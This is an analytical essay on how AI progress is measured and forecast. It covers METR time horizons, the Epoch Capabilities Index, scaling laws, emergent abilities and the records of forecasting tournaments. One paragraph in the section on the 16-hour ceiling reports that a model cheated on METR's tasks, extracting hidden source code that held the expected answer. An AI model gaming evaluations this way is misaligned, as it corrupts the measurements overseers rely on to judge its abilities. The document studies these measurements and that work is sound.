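| Benchmark percentages | S-curve | 98% or more on several hard tests |
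| Prediction error under a 2020 scaling law | Slow decline | about 8% lower each year, if compute grows fivefold |

### Training compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three years later, in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25, nearly 70 times as many. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, so Epoch inferred it.

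Compute is easy to interpret because it is a count that starts at zero, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. But compute is an input, and we can't work out how much better a model will be just from knowing that a company has doubled the compute used to build it.

### METR's 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, proposed a measure of output called the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task.

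METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people. The AI system usually finishes them several times faster.

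| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
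| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's. The first five rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which enlarged METR's set of tasks from 170 to 228. They predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the figures for recent models. The correction lowered those figures by up to 20%, which is small compared with the intervals. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which quoted it two days after the correction.

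From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled between seven and eight times in 35 months. The measured growth rate depends heavily on the start date. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. Over two years, the slowest gives a 13-fold increase and the fastest a 300-fold one. A forecaster who says only that the horizon "grows exponentially" has therefore left out the doubling time, which determines most of the forecast.

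The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. On its old tasks, METR had measured a doubling time of 165 days for progress since 2023. When it changed the tasks and re-estimated the models, the doubling time fell to 131 days, although the models themselves had not changed.

METR reports that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown and would have to guess the ceiling, as would someone counting influenza cases on day 5.

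Each tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

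This makes some of the fast growth since 2024 less impressive. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Most of that increase was in the easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain all of the fast growth, though, because the horizon rose about twelvefold in the following year, when every model in the table was already past 30 minutes.

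### The 16-hour ceiling

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed humans on five of these and estimated the rest. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

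Cheating also made the model's time horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

METR published a new version of the chart in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a harder suite whose tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.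 Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both figures from a report in The Information. If the figures are right, the horizon is still growing exponentially, by a factor of about ten a year.

These results come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. The trends there were also exponential, but the horizons differed greatly between areas, so there is no single time horizon for AI in general.

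### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each model has a level of capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the model's score follows a logistic curve:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

Here s is a constant that sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

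GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, and by 24.7 points in the 21 months after that. Epoch estimates that the pace changed around April 2024 and has measured a steady 14 to 15 points a year since then. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

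The ECI can rise by a steady 14 points a year while the time horizon doubles every few months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. The index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so it rises linearly when the horizon grows exponentially. This agreement doesn't independently confirm either trend, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the same models on both measures.

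The index has no meaningful zero, so GPT-5's score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Growth by a constant factor isn't defined on such a scale. The rate at which scores rise can still change, and at Anthropic it may have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's version of the index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

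By the five-point rule, a slope 1.9 times as steep would cut the horizon's doubling time almost in half. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and was partly catching up.

### Benchmark percentages

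The logistic formula also explains why scores on a benchmark can barely move for a year and then rise to near the maximum within months. Suppose the best model gains 15 ECI points a year and a benchmark has s = 0.2. A model 15 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 5%. Its successor scores 50% a year later, and the next scores 95% the year after that. In the third year the score rises by less than five percentage points, even though capability grows by the same 15 ECI points as before.

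Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, rose steeply in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% in March, 30% in July and 62.7% in September. If we treat the score as a success rate, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) doubled about every three weeks in both periods. The growth looks like a sharp acceleration in percentages because the score gained 30 points in four months and then 32 in six weeks. Three scores from models by different companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show how misleading percentages can be.

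Scores also depend on the test conditions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules, which remove the model's reasoning after each move, and that the same model scored 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The next model can gain at most two more points on this test, however much better it is at mathematics. Scores that level off near the top of a bounded measure are therefore not evidence that progress has stopped.

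Extending the growth of a percentage exponentially is just as bad, because a share of a total cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) completed on their own doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 92% in May 2027 and 184% in December, which is impossible.

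### Scaling laws turn exponential inputs into steady gains

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data or training compute. For a language model, the error measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error followed a power law. When they used compute efficiently, it was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute.

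Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, because it multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The next table shows how long each increase in compute would take if compute grew fivefold a year.

| Compute multiplied by | Time needed | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 years | 89% |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 79% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 years | 50% |

Halving the error takes about 20 doublings of compute, so even rapid growth in compute reduces the error by only about 8% a year. This scaling law can support pessimism, because each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last, or optimism, because the gains continue at a predictable pace as long as somebody pays for the compute.

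The 2020 exponent is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been training models on too little data for their size. Their formula for a model's error includes a floor, because no model can predict every next word of human writing. By their fit, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor. But the floor makes up most of a large model's error, so the total falls by only about 4%.

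### Small gains in reliability can lengthen tasks sharply

Suppose a task consists of n steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of finishing is p^n, the formula that made large circuits so hard to build in the 1950s. Setting it equal to one half gives the number of steps that a model completes half the time:

**n = ln 0.5 / ln p**

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of n = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. At p = 99%, n is 69, and at 99.5% it is 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes this calculation. On a test of single steps, the improvement is half a percentage point and could easily be lost in the noise. But the failure rate has halved, and n is close to 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so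 the task can be twice as long. If developers keep halving the failure rate at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially while the single-step score rises towards 100% by smaller and smaller amounts.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports the general idea. Agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but to struggle with stringing many together.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord expressed the same model in terms of time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. An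 agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could then be trusted with only about ten minutes of work if it had to succeed 99% of the time.

The model, which assumes that failures are independent, is a useful approximation, but METR's results for GPT-5 count against it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were independent, an agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours should almost never have such consistent results. Even on the 90-minute tasks, it would have only about a 7% chance of succeeding on all six of six attempts. Many failures must come from something GPT-5 can't do at all, so repeating the attempt won't help.

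OpenAI's figures allow a second test of whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. Agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so they should have completed about 21% of the four-to-eight-hour ones, but they completed 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. Success therefore fell less with length than a constant failure rate implies. It also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

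Earlier steps also affect later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a long, simple task along with the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had this weakness too, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. But an agent that notices its mistakes can fix them. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps and repairs half of those mistakes, it will get as far as an agent that makes mistakes in 0.5% of steps and repairs none.

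The time horizon has grown much faster than scaling laws alone would predict. Together, the two calculations imply that the horizon would double every 8.6 years if failures per step fell only as fast as the prediction error in the 2020 law. It has actually doubled every few months, so failures on METR's tasks must have fallen far faster than average error on text. More compute is only one reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* credits greater reliability, a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and improvements in reasoning and tool use. Developers have also trained models directly on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

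### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and accuracy then jumped at about 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

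Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump could come from how answers are scored. A ten-digit answer is marked correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Digits correct | Ten-digit answers correct |
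|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. On a test with 100 questions, the models in the first two rows would probably both score zero.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters of the answer were wrong, the sudden jump in performance became a smooth improvement. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They even made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

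Changing the score explains many of the jumps in the original dispute, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at the level of guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters in practice, because someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with only nine correct digits.

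To anticipate such a jump, a forecaster needs a smoother measure that is available before it happens. Someone who tracked accuracy on individual digits could have predicted the correct ten-digit answers, but tracking only whole answers would have produced a series of zeros, which no method can usefully extrapolate.

### Naming the quantity

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can show that AI itself is "improving exponentially", because AI capability has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. One more point on a benchmark may represent a trivial advance or a huge one. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

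His objection applies when somebody uses growth in a measured quantity to forecast "capability", or uses growth on one set of tasks to forecast growth on another. It doesn't apply to forecasts of the measured quantity itself, such as compute in arithmetic operations or task length in hours, because these are well defined and anyone can check whether they doubled.

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real work tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The METR time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Some may exist because real work is messier than a test. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given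 agents different tasks as the models improved, which makes its trend harder to interpret.

The claim that AI is growing exponentially may be true of training compute and of the length of the software tasks AI can complete in METR's tests, but false of the ECI. It makes no sense for a benchmark score that is already at 98%, because the score can't rise above 100%. Without a named quantity, the claim has no definite meaning, and no later measurement could show that it was false.

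## Have AI forecasters underestimated progress, and is exponential-growth bias the reason?

AI forecasters have often underestimated progress, especially on mathematics tests and in AI companies' revenue. They have also overestimated it, for instance in supercomputers and on a popular coding benchmark. Exponential-growth bias may explain a few of the low forecasts, but most have better explanations, such as a new method that nobody had allowed for or growth that sped up after the forecast.

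### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
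|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Forecasters had expected MATH to reach 52% in June 2025, so models made almost four years of expected progress in one year. The jump came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose score appeared on the day of the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked far more accurate.

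The contest's design may explain some of the error. Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety had given only about a 25% chance that scores on MATH would pass 50.3% by 2026.

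Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The forecasting website Metaculus did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. The good forecasts could be partly due to luck, since they covered only two benchmarks over one year. By 2023, the MATH score had already passed the 2021 forecast for 2025, so the last two rounds of that forecast were bound to be underestimates as well.

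### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other large risks. They spent four months making forecasts, arguing about them in teams and revising them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

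| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But language models improved at all of these tasks together, so the forecasters arguably made one big mistake instead of four separate ones.

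Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000. The machines removed 10,000.

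The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. So the superforecasters' trouble with AI doesn't mean they were worse than the experts at forecasting in general.

### The Metaculus tournament

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction.

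This balance was made up of opposite errors, with forecasters expecting too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of new research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but that could have been chance. When they expected too much, they usually missed by a lot, and the true value was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of their range than between there and their median.

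Prieto thinks that not all these questions were good measures of AI. One was about the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts made since then.

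### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people took a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, on where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The last column of the table gives each error as a factor. For percentages, it compares the odds, because a percentage near 100 can't rise much further.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error |
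|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 times too high |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times too low |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 times too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
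| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 times too high |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks and far too low on revenue. That is true if the errors are measured in percentage points. Measured in odds, the error on Cybench was larger than the error on revenue, and the errors on OSWorld and SWE-bench were almost as large. OSWorld scores are also hard to compare over time because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

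The respondents knew more about AI than most people and expected more of it. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third, scored her own forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue, a pattern she calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

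Some of the boldest forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) quotes the AI Futures Project's grading of the scenario, which put progress on its quantitative measures at "roughly 65% of the pace" predicted. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take about three years. The project had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.

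Three of the AI Futures Project's staff still did well in the AI Digest survey, placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Compared with other respondents, one did worst on the SWE-bench question and the other two on the RE-Bench question. All three had overestimated progress on those benchmarks.

### Forecasts for 2026 and later

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and stopped taking answers on 25 January. The questions run to the end of the year, so nobody can score the answers yet. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others, and some of its forecasts can already be checked against results.

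In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes this as a sign that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

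But 33% meant five problems out of 15, as a reader pointed out in the comments. When LEAP asked the question, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20. The forecast was probably too low, but one result on such a small test isn't enough to tell by how much.

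In April and May 2026, LEAP's participants predicted how far METR's 80% time horizon would rise by the end of the year from a baseline of 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested the model in March, so most of the progress that participants expected by December had already happened before the survey opened.

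Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet, but people keep revising them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, describes two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The researchers evidently came to think their field's earlier date was too late. The new date could still be wrong, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how reliable such dates are.

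### The Utah dissertation

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, argued that people underestimate AI because they underestimate exponential growth. It reported six studies of Americans recruited online.

In the first, 213 people predicted in September 2017 when computers would be able to do various tasks, including four that computers had already done. For three of these four, including beating a professional at poker, the median answer was 2020. For the fourth, identifying types of cancer, it was 2030, and 15% of people answered "never". These people hadn't heard what AI could already do, which is a different problem from projecting growth badly. Even someone who projects growth well will make a wrong forecast if their starting point is years out of date.

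In the second study, Meikle expected laypeople to give later dates than AI experts had given in surveys between 2009 and 2013, but they gave earlier ones. The median layperson saw a 50% chance that machines would do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, while the median expert had said 2045. For a machine that could pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation, laypeople said 2030 and experts 2040.

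In the third study, 455 people guessed how much a one-dollar deposit would grow, and most showed exponential-growth bias. At 10% interest, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50% interest, 98% guessed too low for 20 years and 100% for 40 years. However, the question was about a bank account, and Meikle had asked people not to calculate. He acknowledges that someone forecasting technology can use a calculator.

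The other three studies were mainly about whether people reject forecasts they dislike. In one, 639 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about the future, such as that computers and robots will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Average agreement was 4.16 when the statements mentioned no consequences and 3.66 when they mentioned bad ones, such as mass unemployment. Mentioning good consequences made no difference to agreement.

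In another study, 802 people said how far computers were ahead of or behind humans or chimpanzees in intelligence, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then told them what their answers implied after 50 years. Someone who believed that humans were 1,000 times as intelligent as computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans. People were a little less willing to accept such results about humans (4.29) than about chimpanzees (4.54). Both averages were close to the middle of the scale, so people were lukewarm about the results even after Meikle did the compounding for them.

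The last study tried to combine the two biases. It told 909 people that computers would either replace or help workers in a number of jobs that grew by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. Participants then rated their agreement that this would happen in essentially all jobs by the year the growth rate implied, which was 4516, 2101 or 2055. Agreement was slightly lower for the fastest growth (3.63) than for the slowest (3.99). But a claim about 2055 is much bolder than one about 4516, so people could have doubted it without misjudging growth. Unwelcome consequences also lowered agreement, but they didn't significantly strengthen the effect of fast growth.

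None of the six studies measured both growth bias and AI forecasts in the same people. They show that people underestimate compound interest and are behind on AI news. Meikle argues that one causes the other, but his second study counts against this.

### Did forecasters fail to compound?

If exponential-growth bias caused a low forecast, the forecast should be close to a straight line, or at least well below the exponential trend at the time. We can check this for several of the low forecasts.

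The median revenue forecast wasn't linear, even though revenue seems the best case for the bias because it compounds and the forecast was only about half of the result. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, an increase of $1.7 billion, or 36%, in four months. Adding $1.7 billion every four months would have given $11.5 billion at the end of 2025, while growth of 36% every four months would have given $16.2 billion.

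The median forecast was $16 billion, almost exactly what the exponential gives. That exponential is a rough trend based on two points, and respondents had seen only the first. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, a fair reading of growth at the time. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold. An unbiased forecaster would have missed that too, unless they had a reason to expect growth to speed up.

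The 2021 forecasts for MATH don't look linear either. They were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for 2022 through 2025, each between 1.5 and 1.8 times the value before it. Adding the first year's expected gain of 5.8 points every year would have given only 30% in 2025. The forecasters had expected progress to accelerate, and Steinhardt remembers finding their 2025 figure surprisingly high.

Forecasts of spending look much more like exponential-growth bias. Hadshar and the organisers of the 2022 tournament compared participants' forecasts for the most expensive AI training run with estimates by Epoch. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending would grow 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' implied 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch extended past trends and used a range of 34% to 91%.

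These growth rates aren't directly comparable, because the tournament's figures are averages from 2024 to 2050. Over 26 years, 34% a year multiplies spending by about 2,000, and 91% multiplies it by about 20 million. Starting from $60 million, the higher rate would bring the cost of a single training run to more than $1,000 trillion, many times the annual output of the world economy, so anyone forecasting to 2050 had to assume that growth would slow. The forecasts for 2024 are easier to judge. Superforecasters expected the largest run that year to cost $35 million, although Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million.

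The teams' written reasons also suggest that many of them understood compounding but thought the exponential trend would end or had already ended. One team noted that the efficiency of training image-recognition models had improved 44-fold in seven years, and correctly calculated that the same pace would bring another 8.7-fold improvement from 2020 to 2024 and a 222-fold improvement from 2020 to 2030. Another team thought such a rate was "very hard to sustain". On spending, teams argued that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that investors' easy money was running out and that developers were short of text to train on.

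Hadshar also put the tournament's figures into Epoch's model of when AI will transform the economy, meaning that world output in one year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The model gives a 76% chance of this by 2070 with Epoch's own inputs, and 53% with the superforecasters' slower growth in spending and efficiency. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Their lower growth rates therefore account for only 23 points of the 72-point gap. The rest may be because they doubted the model itself, or doubted that capable AI would raise economic growth so much.

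The tournament's individual forecasters did no better than trend extrapolation. Supporters of the bias explanation could cite this result, but it covers all 38 questions and provides almost no evidence about exponential growth in AI. The forecasters also did no better than a rule that nothing would change, which underestimates growth more than any biased forecaster would. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

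The Metaculus forecasts of computing power were too high, which is evidence against the bias because computing power does grow exponentially. The evidence is weak because the forecasts covered short periods. If computing power per dollar doubles every two or three years, a forecast for a year or two ahead covers one doubling at most. When McGowan and colleagues asked people in Dublin about savings that doubled 1.4 times, the median answer was only 16% too low. Prieto also found that accuracy didn't get worse on questions with longer horizons, but he was mostly comparing horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years.

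The best evidence for the bias comes from the LEAP panel's forecasts of time horizons. Participants predicted the horizon at the end of 2026 and when a model would reach 80% success on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. We can extend each group's 2026 forecast to eight hours either by keeping the same doubling time or by adding the same number of hours in each period.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, with constant doubling time | Eight hours, adding equal amounts | Median answer |
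|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answer matches a linear extrapolation, and the other two groups predicted even slower progress. The experts' forecast for 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's average for the 50% horizon since 2019. But their forecast for the eight-hour horizon implies that the next doubling would take two years or more.

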